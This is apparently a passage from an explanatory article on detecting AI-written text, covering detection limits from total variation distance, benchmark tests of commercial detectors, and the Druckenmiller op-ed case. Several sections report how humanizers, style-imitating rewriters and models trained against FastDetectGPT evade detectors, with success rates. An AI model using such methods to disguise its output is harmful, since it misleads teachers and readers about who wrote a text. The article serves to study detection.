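Gemini did well largely by copying. With each of two prompts, one of which strongly warned against copying, it wrote reviews containing about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples. The customers had repeated only 58 sentences between their own two sets of reviews. An investigator with the same samples could find the copied sentences with a simple search. Gupta and Ishihara had also chosen customers with unusually consistent styles, which were easier to imitate, so the models might do even worse with most people.

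More determined attackers have done better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which Alperin and colleagues used open-source models to attack authorship verification systems. The attacks disguised the real author in up to 92% of attempts and impersonated a chosen author in up to 78%.

### From known authors to AI text

A student who submits AI text usually needs only to disguise it, not to impersonate anyone, so it should do little to reassure people who build detectors that GPT-4o and the newer models failed as impersonators. An imitation can fail to match its target and still be harder to recognize as AI, as imitations were in Epoch AI's tests.

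Detector builders can generate more AI text whenever they need it, while Mosteller and Wallace had to work with what Madison had already written. Detector builders also only have to recognize one class of writer, rather than identify an individual.

Mosteller and Wallace knew how often both of their candidates used "upon", but someone building an AI-text detector has to allow for everyone who might have written the text, including people she has no samples from. If one of those people writes as a model does, the detector may flag that person's work, however many AI samples the builder has collected.

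A school with a student's earlier essays can instead compare them with a new one to check whether the same person wrote it. The results with GPT-4o suggest that this could expose a crude AI imitation. But an essay by a classmate would also fail, and a person's writing habits change with the task and over time. A mismatch is a reason to ask the student about the essay, but it doesn't show that AI wrote it.

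Afroz and colleagues' result on the contest entries suggests that a detector trained on one group's disguised writing may miss the disguises of a more skilled group.

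## Mathematical limits on detection

Better training may help a detector catch skilled disguises it now misses, but it can't help with a text that a person and a model are equally likely to write, because the wording gives no evidence of which one wrote it. In 2023 two groups of researchers, both mostly at the University of Maryland, worked out how far this overlap between human and AI writing limits every possible detector, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

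### Total variation distance

Suppose people and an AI model both write one-sentence thank-you notes, and only three sentences are possible. The probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Human | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for the help." | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |
| "Thank you for your help." | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| "I appreciate your assistance." | 20% | 50% | 0.3 |

The **total variation distance** (TV) between the two sources is half the sum of the differences, which is 0.3 here. TV is 0 when two sources write every sentence equally often and 1 when they have no sentence in common.

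A detector that flags only the third sentence catches 50% of AI notes and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, a gap of 30 points. If it also flags the second sentence, the rates rise to 80% and 50%, and the gap is still 30 points. No rule can widen it. Each flagged sentence adds its AI probability to the detection rate and its human probability to the false positive rate. The widest gap therefore comes from flagging the sentences that AI writes more often, and that gap equals the TV. The same reasoning holds for essays, although there are vastly more possible essays than three. For any detector,

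detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI essays of some kind were 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 11% of the AI essays.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is also the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. At each false positive rate, the detection rate can't exceed that rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 100%. Averaging this ceiling gives

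AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The limit is 0.595 at a TV of 0.1, barely better than guessing, and 0.875 at a TV of 0.5. Perfect detection needs a TV of 1. As Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?*, that would mean a person could never write any text that a model might produce.

Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models would write more like people. If so, the total variation distance between AI and human text shrinks as models improve, and even the best possible detector gets worse.

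### Evidence from many samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that investigators often have more than one text. Someone who suspects a social media account is a bot can look at hundreds of posts, and the weak evidence from each adds up. In the thank-you note example, TV is 0.3 for one note and 0.39 for two independent notes from the same source.

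A general guarantee follows from standard inequalities in three steps:

1. For each possible text, multiply its human and AI probabilities and take the square root, then add up the results. The total, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical sources and 0 for sources that never overlap. For the thank-you notes it is about 0.93.
2. For *n* independent samples, raise that number to the power *n*.
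3. The coefficient for one sample is never more than √(1 − TV²), and the TV of the whole collection is never less than 1 minus the collection's coefficient.

Together these give

TV of *n* samples ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

At a TV of 0.1 per sample, 600 samples have a combined TV of at least 1 − 0.99^300, or about 0.95. A looser formula in Chakraborty and colleagues' proof gives a lower bound of 0.90. At a combined TV of 0.95, there is a threshold where the false positive rate and the share of missed AI accounts total at most 5%.

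| TV of one sample | Highest possible AUROC on one sample | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Samples that guarantee a combined TV of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 597 |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% | 2,394 |

Halving the total variation distance (TV) between two sources roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to tell them apart, though fewer may be enough, depending on how the sources differ. Suppose 10% of AI posts contained a phrase that no person ever used. The TV would be 0.1, and 29 posts would be enough. If instead people used a contraction in 55% of posts and AI in 45%, the TV would also be 0.1, but telling them apart would take nearly 400 posts.

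Chakraborty and colleagues wrongly assume that the best detector always reaches the AUROC limit. For the thank-you notes, the limit is 0.755, but the best detector scores 0.695. Their conclusion still holds, because at a combined TV of 0.95 the best AUROC must be at least 0.975.

In a test on text from GPT-2, an early language model, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores followed bell curves, averaging two of them would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

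### What independence requires

Samples are independent if, once we know who or what wrote them, reading some doesn't help us predict the others. Sentences from one essay aren't independent, because they share a topic, an argument and a tone. If the first page contains no contractions, the rest probably won't either. We therefore learn little more about the source from six hundred such sentences than from the first few dozen.

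Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent sentences, measuring the dependence within each topic on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that detection remains possible whenever TV is above zero, but their formula doesn't support so broad a claim, because the number of sentences it requires includes a term that grows with the length of the text. At a TV of 0.1, with ten sentences on each topic, the guarantee disappears once the dependence exceeds about 0.06, however long the text is, although detection might still work.

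AI essays may also contain sentences that anyone might have written. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) shows that detection requires more sentences as the share of these sentences in an essay rises. If they make up half the essay, the average total variation distance (TV) per sentence halves, so detection takes about four times as many sentences.

An account's posts come closer to being independent samples, since posts from different days on different subjects have less in common. But they usually share one author, and the calculation compares AI posts with posts by people in general. Suppose a detector flags 10% of human posts and 20% of AI posts. Out of 600 posts, a typical person will have about 60 flagged and an AI account about 120, an easy difference to see. But a person whose formal style gets 20% of her posts flagged will also have about 120, and collecting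 more of her posts will only make the false accusation look more certain. Samples of her writing from before chatbots existed could prevent this mistake.

All the posts must also come from the same source. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), a study of LinkedIn, followed authors whose use of AI rose and fell over time. Its 995,629 posts came from 420,288 authors, an average of about 2.4 posts per author, so a sample like this has far fewer than 600 posts from a typical author.

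### Whether better models write more like people

Sadasivan and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that total variation distance (TV) shrinks as models improve. They trained small networks on artificial sequences of three symbols, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks had a lower TV from the source. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned from. To make this manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, and TV again fell as the model grew. Grouping words can lower the measured TV but not raise it, so the true TV could have been much higher.

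Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that training a model to predict the next word can make its output nearly indistinguishable from its training text. The guarantee covers detectors up to a chosen size that examine a limited stretch of text. The proof is for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most chatbots. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, calling detection "a transient phenomenon" on the grounds that training aims to match human text.

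That is the goal of only the first stage of training, which produces a base model. Companies then train the base model further to be helpful, polite and clear, and this post-training can make its writing less like ordinary human text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings in five genres, from news to fiction. They kept only continuations close in length to the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' text and 9.2% of the base models' text, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

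Commercial detectors may have been trained on little base-model text, so those low figures don't prove that base models write like people. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on text from a base model and several post-trained versions. It was 97.3% accurate on the base model and perfect on some of the others. Post-training made the text easier to recognize, but base-model text was already easy to recognize for a detector trained on examples of it.

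Results from 2026 also suggest that progress alone does not make detection fail. Models had improved enormously since GPT-2, but the detectors in Epoch AI's tests still caught nearly all text written from a basic prompt. An update to Pangram improved its results on GPT 5.4, which would have been impossible if that model's writing were indistinguishable from human writing.

People who want to close the gap have better prospects. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) first tested models trained to fool a detector called FastDetectGPT. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, although reversing its ranking would give 0.65 again. The AUROC of a second detector, which compared writing style with 100 examples from the original model, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The training had defeated one detector without bringing the text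 much closer to human writing.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter that imitates the styles of particular people, and none of the nine detectors they tried could reliably recognize its rewritten Reddit comments from one comment alone. Even sets of up to 50 comments were hard to detect, though larger sets were easier. With blog posts, which the rewriter hadn't trained on, five were enough. These results support both sides of the 2023 dispute, because deliberate imitation can make one short text very hard to classify, but a large collection can still reveal the difference.

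Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging several documents together, especially in universities, where a false accusation does serious harm. They point out that teachers keep students' earlier essays and that conference organizers can pool reports by the same reviewer. But a student may have used AI for only one essay, and averaging it with nine the student wrote unaided would hide the AI use.

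A more capable model does not necessarily write more like a person. The total variation distance (TV) between its text and human text depends largely on how its makers and users want it to write. Most companies currently train their models towards a recognizable style, but users who want to evade detection can steer the text away from that style.

### What nobody has measured

The first formula implies that TV is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate. One current detector caught 97.3% of the AI texts in a test at a false positive rate of 0.3%, so TV on that test material was at least 0.97, apart from sampling error. The pessimistic argument doesn't apply to those texts, though it might apply to a different genre or to text from a good rewriter.

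A poor test result doesn't show that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is low. As Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, the detector may simply be bad. The theorems describe an ideal detector that uses the exact probability of each text from each source and flags a text when it is more probable from AI than from a human. No real detector can do this, because the probabilities for human text are unknown.

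Researchers also can't easily estimate TV from samples. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian et al., 2026) shows how to estimate it efficiently for two language models when the probability of each possible next word is available, but people can't supply such probabilities. With finished texts alone, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Even checking whether two sources of 100-digit strings of zeros and ones are identical can take on the order of 2^50 samples, about a quadrillion.

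Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the best possible AUROC from samples, and their estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. That rise is weak evidence because most six-word sequences appear only once in a few hundred passages, so even two collections by the same writers would seem to have little in common.

TV also differs from writer to writer. Garland applied the first formula to individual students, using an invented example in which 10% of them write so much like a model that the TV is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 75% of the essays those students write themselves. Those essays alone make up at least 7.5% of all human-written essays. If the university capped the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

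Garland says that the share of such students is unknown, but the same formula sets an upper limit on it where a detector's false positive rate has been measured. If Pangram achieves its reported false positive rate of 0.02% on English academic writing and catches at least 80% of AI text in that genre, fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the human documents can come from writers within 0.05 of the AI. Garland's 10% would then be far too high for that material. It could be closer to the true share for short, formulaic assignments, which leave both students and models less room to vary.

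The theorems assume that every text comes from one of two sources, a person or a model. Schnell's own article came from both, since GPT-5.6 Pro drafted portions of it and Schnell then rewrote most sections. TV has no definite value until somebody decides whether such texts count as human or AI.

The limits also apply only to the evidence a detector receives. Schnell contrasts a finished essay with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell whether an unseen respondent is a machine and can choose each question after hearing the last answer. A teacher can similarly ask a student to defend an argument or apply it to a new example. The answers are new evidence, and the teacher can choose questions that should be much easier for someone who wrote the essay than for someone who didn't.

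## Tests of current AI-text detectors

In January 2023 OpenAI released a free detector that caught 26% of AI texts in the company's own test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). It was therefore only about three times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one, and OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy". Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The 18 essays flagged by all seven had unusually low perplexity, perhaps because people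 writing in a second language often keep to common words and phrases.

Newer detectors can do much better on essays by English learners. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged none of 3,909 such essays. The 2023 test used different essays, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of essays is unlikely to explain the gap between 61% and zero. People still cite the old figure as if it described current products. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) opens with it and concludes that detectors misread international students more than any other group. That was true of the seven detectors from 2023 and may still be true of some weaker ones, but on this evidence it isn't true of Pangram 4, at least for essays that students wrote without AI help.

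### Unaltered text

Rajendhran and colleagues also compared 17 existing detectors, and several they had trained themselves, on essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. The table gives average results for some of these detectors on 19 sets of human documents and 19 sets of AI documents that nobody had tried to disguise.

| Detector | Method | AI documents caught | Human documents wrongly flagged |
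|---|---|---|---|
| ProseLens (the team's own) | Classifier | 98.9% | 0.7% |
| MELD | Classifier | 98.2% | 8.2% |
| Pangram 4 | Classifier | 97.3% | 0.3% |
| EditLens-3B | Classifier | 81.8% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Word predictability | 75.3% | 23.0% |
| Binoculars | Word predictability | 40.3% | 1.0% |
| Plain word probability | Word predictability | 4.4% | 2.6% |

In these tests, Pangram 4 was more than 300 times as likely to flag an AI-written text as a human-written one. This likelihood ratio was about 3 for Fast-DetectGPT, no better than for the detector OpenAI withdrew. A claim about how accurate "AI detectors" are therefore means little unless it names the detector.

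The team had set the threshold for plain word probability to flag 1% of human web documents, but it flagged 2.6% of the human documents here.

Nearly all of Pangram 4's false positives came from two of the 19 human sets. It flagged as AI 3.3% of the human texts in a general collection of academic, news, fiction and web writing, and 2.4% of a set of expert reviews of research proposals. On each of the other 17 sets it flagged 0.3% or less. Either the texts in those two sets are harder to classify, or some of them weren't written entirely by humans. Pangram 4 caught at least 94% of the AI documents in most sets, but only 76% in one set of peer reviews.

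The team measured false positives on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, which were almost certainly written by humans because they predate ChatGPT by more than three years. Pangram 4 flagged none. In a separate study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from a control period, which were used as human text. Both results suggest a false positive rate of at most a few in ten thousand for pages like these. Such pages are also close to the easiest test for a detector like Pangram, because its makers trained an earlier version on human documents from 2021 or before.

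Rajendhran's team isn't wholly independent of Pangram. It received research credits from the company, and one member, Jenna Russell, co-wrote the technical report on Pangram 4. But outside tests of earlier versions of Pangram's detector agree with the team's results on human text. Epoch AI gave three commercial detectors 495 passages that 99 established writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, about one in ten of the fiction passages tested. An earlier Authors Guild test, mentioned by The Decoder, found Originality.ai reliable on human writing, so a detector can do well on one test of human text and noticeably worse on another.

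*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited the same three commercial detectors and an open one. According to a summary from the Chicago Booth business school, the commercial detectors did at least reasonably well on medium and long passages but were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

Language makes an even bigger difference. Rajendhran's team had a model write documents in 24 languages and found that Pangram 4 caught all of them in German, Spanish and Arabic, 69% in Tamil and none in Amharic. It flagged no human pages in Amharic either, but because it flagged nothing in that language, the lack of false positives doesn't show that it can tell AI text from human text. When the team translated a sample of the AI documents from all 24 languages into English, Pangram 4 caught every one.

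Users can also give a detector text it wasn't built for. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists and warns about errors in text extracted from PDF files. A teacher who uploads a whole term paper as a PDF could easily include the reference list without thinking.

### Disguised text

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each: a rewrite made with the full article at hand, a rewrite made without it, and a new abstract written from the article alone. They then ran every version through one commercial humanizer, a tool that rewords AI text to disguise its origin. GPTZero missed more than 96% of the humanized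 AI versions, and Pangram 3.2 missed about the same share.

Two months later, Rajendhran's team reported that humanizers and other attacks lowered Pangram 4's average detection rate over seven collections of text only from 99.7% to 94.7%.

One obvious explanation is that Pangram 4 is a newer version, but that accounts for little of the difference. Rajendhran's team also ran Pangram 4 on the older half of Karr's abstracts, those from 2013 to 2015:

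| Test material | Detector | Caught before disguise | Caught after disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karr's abstracts, 2013–15 | Pangram 3.2 | 81% | 1.5% |
| Karr's abstracts, 2013–15 | GPTZero | 56% | 4% |
| Karr's abstracts, 2013–15 | Pangram 4 | 96% | 9% |
| AI peer reviews, a different humanizer | Pangram 4 | 98% | 79% |
| Mixed genres under 500 words, a third humanizer | Pangram 4 | 99.5% | 85% |
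| Mixed genres of 500 words or more, the same third humanizer | Pangram 4 | 100% | 99.9% |

Pangram 4 labeled 91% of Karr's humanized abstracts as human, despite an average loss of only 4.9 points across attacks. That average excludes the abstracts because Rajendhran's team classed the ideas in them as human and averaged only over texts with AI ideas. It also includes many crude attacks, such as adding spelling errors or swapping in synonyms, which Pangram 4 almost always detected. With many such attacks in the average, the loss will be small even if one or two humanizers work well.

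Length explains part of the rest. Karr's abstracts averaged 229 words after humanizing, and the last two rows of the table show that Pangram 4 does worse on short humanized texts. But it still caught 85% of them in that collection, compared with 9% of Karr's abstracts. Subject matter may also have contributed. In Epoch AI's test of AI imitating particular authors, scientific writing was the hardest genre, and Pangram missed 25% of the scientific imitations but only 1% of the fiction.

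Detection results depend heavily on the humanizer. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyses a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanizers on the same 33 AI texts each month and scores the results with seven commercial detectors. In October 2026 the detectors gave one tool's output an average 96% probability of being human. The tool that Karr's team had used came last, at 13%. Its makers may have changed it since Karr's study, or the detectors may have learned to recognize its current output. The leaderboard also uses essays, blog posts and business writing rather than scientific abstracts. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

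A trained detector should do better against a humanizer if its training data included that humanizer's output or something similar. The results fit that idea, although companies don't publish full lists of what they train on. ProseLens caught 99% of the AI peer reviews in the table after humanizing, well ahead of Pangram 4. On the mixed genres, Pangram 4 caught 94% over all lengths and ProseLens caught 64%. If some detectors were better against humanizers in general, the same detector should have won both times, so a good result against one humanizer is weak evidence of how a detector will do against another.

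Asking a general-purpose AI model doesn't solve the problem either. When Karr's team tried this with GPT-5 Nano, a small model, it flagged 70% to 80% of the humanized AI versions. But it also flagged 47% of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so its flags were weak evidence of AI writing. Wang and colleagues had more success with Jev, a model that chooses between stated options. They gave it passages based on US government prose and asked who had produced each one. At a threshold with 5% false positives, Jev caught 57% of the humanized passages, while four specialized detectors caught 5% to 20%. Wang's team set that threshold using the test texts, so Jev would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

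Humanizers can also damage the text they rewrite. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that had any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which weren't anyone's actual words. But even excluding quotations, 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents. There were only 20 suitable documents per tool, so the figures for individual tools are rough.

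This damage gives an examiner something to look for besides style, as the cracked ink did in Mark Hofmann's forgeries. A teacher can check a humanized essay's quotations against their sources. Students misquote sources too, so a wrong quotation is far weaker evidence than cracked ink. The tools that evaded detectors best tended to alter more details, but with only 11 tools, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

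### Human writing edited by AI

Many people use AI openly to improve text they wrote themselves. In the lightest of its three treatments, Karr's team gave the model only the original abstract and had it write a new version. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 48%. The prompt asked for a rewrite that would "sound better and more human-like", which goes well beyond correcting grammar, though the team calls these edits light.

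A detector can also flag human text after a model makes only small corrections. In one set of student essays that Rajendhran's team used, Pangram 4 flagged 55% of the human essays after a model made minor corrections and 94% after a model rewrote them but kept the content. In another set, a model edited each human draft eight times in a row. Pangram 4 flagged none of the original drafts and 48% of the final versions.

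Some of these flags don't mean that Pangram 4 called the text AI-written. Pangram reports what share of a text is human, AI-assisted or AI. Rajendhran's team counted AI-assisted text as half AI and flagged any text that scored at least one half. An essay labelled entirely "AI-assisted", which would be a fair description of a corrected essay, therefore counted as a flag.

Other studies found similar jumps. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of human letters to a journal as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished them. The score also depends on which model does the polishing. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, had two models improve human abstracts. GPTZero gave the versions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro an average AI score of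 56%, and the versions from OpenAI's o1 an average of 20%.

Karr's team concludes that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. This is a reasonable warning about policy, because if a university allows AI editing but punishes people on the basis of a score alone, the student who polished her own essay is in more danger than the one who humanized a chatbot's. But the two figures don't measure a detector's errors in the same way. An AI rewrite of a human abstract counts as AI text in the rate at which humanized rewrites escape detection, but the same kind of rewrite counts as human text in the rate at which detectors wrongly flag edited abstracts. Karr's team acknowledges this in an appendix and warns against putting the two rates in one table of errors.

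Translation has caused less trouble than editing, even though Pangram's documentation excludes it. Pangram 4 flagged about 0.1% of human-written peer reviews translated by a model, and about 2% of human-written web pages that a model had translated into English from 24 languages. A faithful translation presumably keeps more of the writer's phrasing than polishing does. So a student who writes in her first language and has a model translate the essay may be less likely to be flagged than one who writes in English and has a model polish it, although Karr's team treats both as risky for English learners.

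Detector companies respond to mixed text partly by withholding weak results. A vice-president of Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, told Times Higher Education that the company doesn't report scores below 20% and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result.

### Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

On 24 August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an opinion column in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticized the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Pangram flagged the column as 100% AI-generated. One reader had already noticed stock phrases such as "There is a quieter cost, too" (Hensher, 2026, *Stanley Druckenmiller's AI use signals a bleak future for writing*). Druckenmiller told the news site NOTUS, "Of course I used AI" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Druckenmiller says he used AI to write WSJ op-ed criticizing Bessent*).

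The Wall Street Journal's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended Druckenmiller, saying that what mattered was whether a column "reflects an author's original argument" and that nobody could doubt this one was his "genuine opinion". Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal added no note about the use of AI, and that its newsroom follows different standards from its opinion pages. LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some newsroom staff and their union worried about the precedent.

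Both sides could accept Pangram's result, because they disagreed about what the use of AI meant. Gigot's defence also doesn't separate the claim that Druckenmiller holds the opinion from the claim that the argument for it is his own. Druckenmiller could sincerely hold the opinion and still have taken the argument from a chatbot. His long public record supports the first claim, but only his notes or his exchanges with the chatbot could establish the second, and Gigot cited neither.

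Rajendhran's team built IdeaLens to judge where a document's ideas came from, whoever wrote the words. By "ideas" the team means what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order. It trained the detector as follows:

1. The team collected about a million English web documents of at least 500 words. An earlier version of Pangram, 3.3.2, had labelled each one either entirely human or entirely AI.
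2. A language model turned each document into an outline. Every item had a role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal", and a short description of the content. The outline of Druckenmiller's column has 17 items.
3. A model paraphrased the outline, so that almost none of the document's original wording remained.
4. A classifier learned to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline.

ProseLens, the detector in the earlier tables, is the control. The team trained it on the same documents and labels but gave it the full text. Any difference between the two detectors must therefore come from using outlines instead of full text.

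To test IdeaLens, the team had AI models write new versions of 237 human documents, using six increasingly detailed prompts for each. Every version was entirely in a model's words, but those from more detailed prompts followed more of the human author's plan.

| What the model received | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | 94.9% | 100% |
| Also the genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 100% |
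| Also the main theme | 86.1% | 100% |
| Also the order of the parts | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Also the full outline | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| The full outline, with orders to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% |

Detection drops sharply when the model receives the content of each part. A long prompt alone doesn't cause this drop. When the plans came from AI documents instead, IdeaLens flagged at least 96% of the results at every level of detail.

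This test favours IdeaLens somewhat. The final prompt contains an outline made by the same process that IdeaLens uses to extract an outline from a document, and the new versions kept 99% of the outline's items. If IdeaLens classified the original as human, it would probably classify the new version the same way. The result is good evidence that IdeaLens withstands rewording, but weaker evidence that it can identify human ideas in the form people give them to a chatbot, such as a few messy notes.

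In a smaller but harder reverse test, 17 computer science students and faculty wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-written stories, without seeing the AI's text. They wrote in person to discourage cheating. IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 stories (68%), while Pangram 4 flagged four and ProseLens none. IdeaLens flagged only about 0.1% of ordinary human stories, so it was clearly detecting something from the AI plots. Some of this was trivial, such as names the AI often used, including "Mara" for a character and "Bellweather" for a town. Replacing the names lowered IdeaLens's average score only from 80% to 69%, so most of the effect came from elsewhere. The writers had generally added events or details to the stories it missed.

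The main weakness of IdeaLens is its training labels. Nobody has a million documents with a reliable record of who thought of the ideas, so the team used Pangram 3.3.2's labels for who wrote the words and assumed that the ideas usually came from the same source. That assumption fails when a person plans an article carefully and lets a model write it, because the article would be labelled as an example of AI ideas. The labels may be unreliable even about the words. When the team ran Pangram 4 on 263 documents that Pangram 3.3.2 had labelled AI, it agreed on only about 73%. IdeaLens can correct for some mislabelled examples by learning the general pattern, but its score still measures how closely an outline resembles the outlines of documents that Pangram 3.3.2 flagged.

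Results can also change from one run to the next, because the language model doesn't always write the same outline. Over five runs, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents, but for only about half of those near the threshold.

IdeaLens gave Druckenmiller's column a 98.3% probability of containing ideas from AI, above its threshold of 86.3%. The team says this isn't direct evidence of how he wrote it. The column mentions his earlier warnings about government spending, so he may have asked a chatbot to write up views he had held for years. If those views are also common in AI-written articles about the national debt, IdeaLens could flag them even if they were his own. The score is a reason to ask Druckenmiller for his notes, but it doesn't refute Gigot.

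### Human text since 2022

Measuring a false positive rate requires text known to be human-written, which has been harder to find since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Karr's team ran the detectors on the original abstracts as well as the AI versions. Neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013–15. Of the 336 from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%.

Pangram flagged 2% of recent abstracts in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. A change over time explains theology's high rate better than a permanent feature of the field does. Karr's team found that scores tended to rise with long words and academic vocabulary, so the detectors might be mistaking scholarly prose for AI. But theologians used long words in 2013 too, and the detectors flagged none of their abstracts from that period.

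The most likely change is that authors started using AI. Pangram had no false positives among 306 older abstracts, so its true false positive rate on such abstracts was probably below about 1%. If that rate still held for recent abstracts, only about three of the 50 it flagged would be mistakes. But the rate may have risen, because people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its phrases, and a detector trained on older human writing could then flag what they write more often. Without knowing which authors used AI, nobody can say how many of the 50 flags were mistakes.

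Some recent published text is AI-written, so a researcher who treats all of it as human will overstate a detector's false positive rate, possibly by a lot. Using a detector to remove suspicious texts first will understate the rate, because this also removes human texts that the detector wrongly flagged. A detector trained on AI-written abstracts labelled as human will also classify similar abstracts as human.

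Old text avoids this problem, and researchers can use it to correct estimates for recent text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* relies mainly on an open detector that flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 older web pages, or about 8%. Pangram 4 flagged none of those 1,593, which suggests that they were the open detector's mistakes and not early AI text. But this correction assumes that people still write much as they used to.

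Watching people write is the most direct way to get recent text of known origin, but it is slow. Rajendhran's team collected only 50 stories this way. People wrote the words, so the four stories that Pangram 4 flagged (8%) were false positives. With so few stories, the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%, and the team suspects that the AI's choice of names caused the flags. Even so, a false-positive rate near zero on web pages from 2019 may not apply to someone who writes today with ideas from a chatbot.

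## Watermarks and records of origin

A detector is used on text that nobody prepared for checking, whereas banknote makers design genuine notes to be hard to copy and easy to check.

### What an easily copied banknote costs

In 1797, during the war with France, the Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold and began issuing £1 and £2 notes. According to the American Numismatic Association's *The Satirical Notes of George Cruikshank*, the notes were badly designed and made, and many of the poor people who now handled them couldn't read.

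The Bank of England's *Freshfields Prison Correspondence 1781-1840* explains that forging a Bank note became a capital crime in 1697, and that knowingly passing a forged one later did too. Between 1797 and 1821 the Bank prosecuted more than 2,000 people, and the state executed about 300. Forgers continued anyway, and from January 1812 to April 1818 the Bank's officers marked 131,331 notes as forged, about 21,000 a year. This inspection did little to help a shopkeeper who had already accepted a forged note, because the Bank refused to pay for it.

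The Bank also received proposals for notes that were harder to copy. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member of Parliament said in April 1818 that he had heard the Bank had turned down one of them, by the inventor Alexander Tilloch, because of the expense. He was certain that the prosecutions had cost no less. The crisis eased after the Bank returned to gold payments in 1821 and withdrew the small notes. The episode is evidence of the harm an easily copied note can do, but it doesn't prove that a better design would have worked.

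Modern banknotes are better evidence for that. Euro notes have raised print, a watermark and a hologram that changes when tilted, and anyone can check these in a few seconds. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that 444,000 counterfeits were withdrawn that year, or 14 for every million genuine notes. Most were easy to spot because their security features were poor or missing, according to The Brussels Times' *Counterfeit euro cases drop to record low, but vigilance urged by ECB*. The figure excludes undetected counterfeits, and card payments and better policing may also have helped keep it low.

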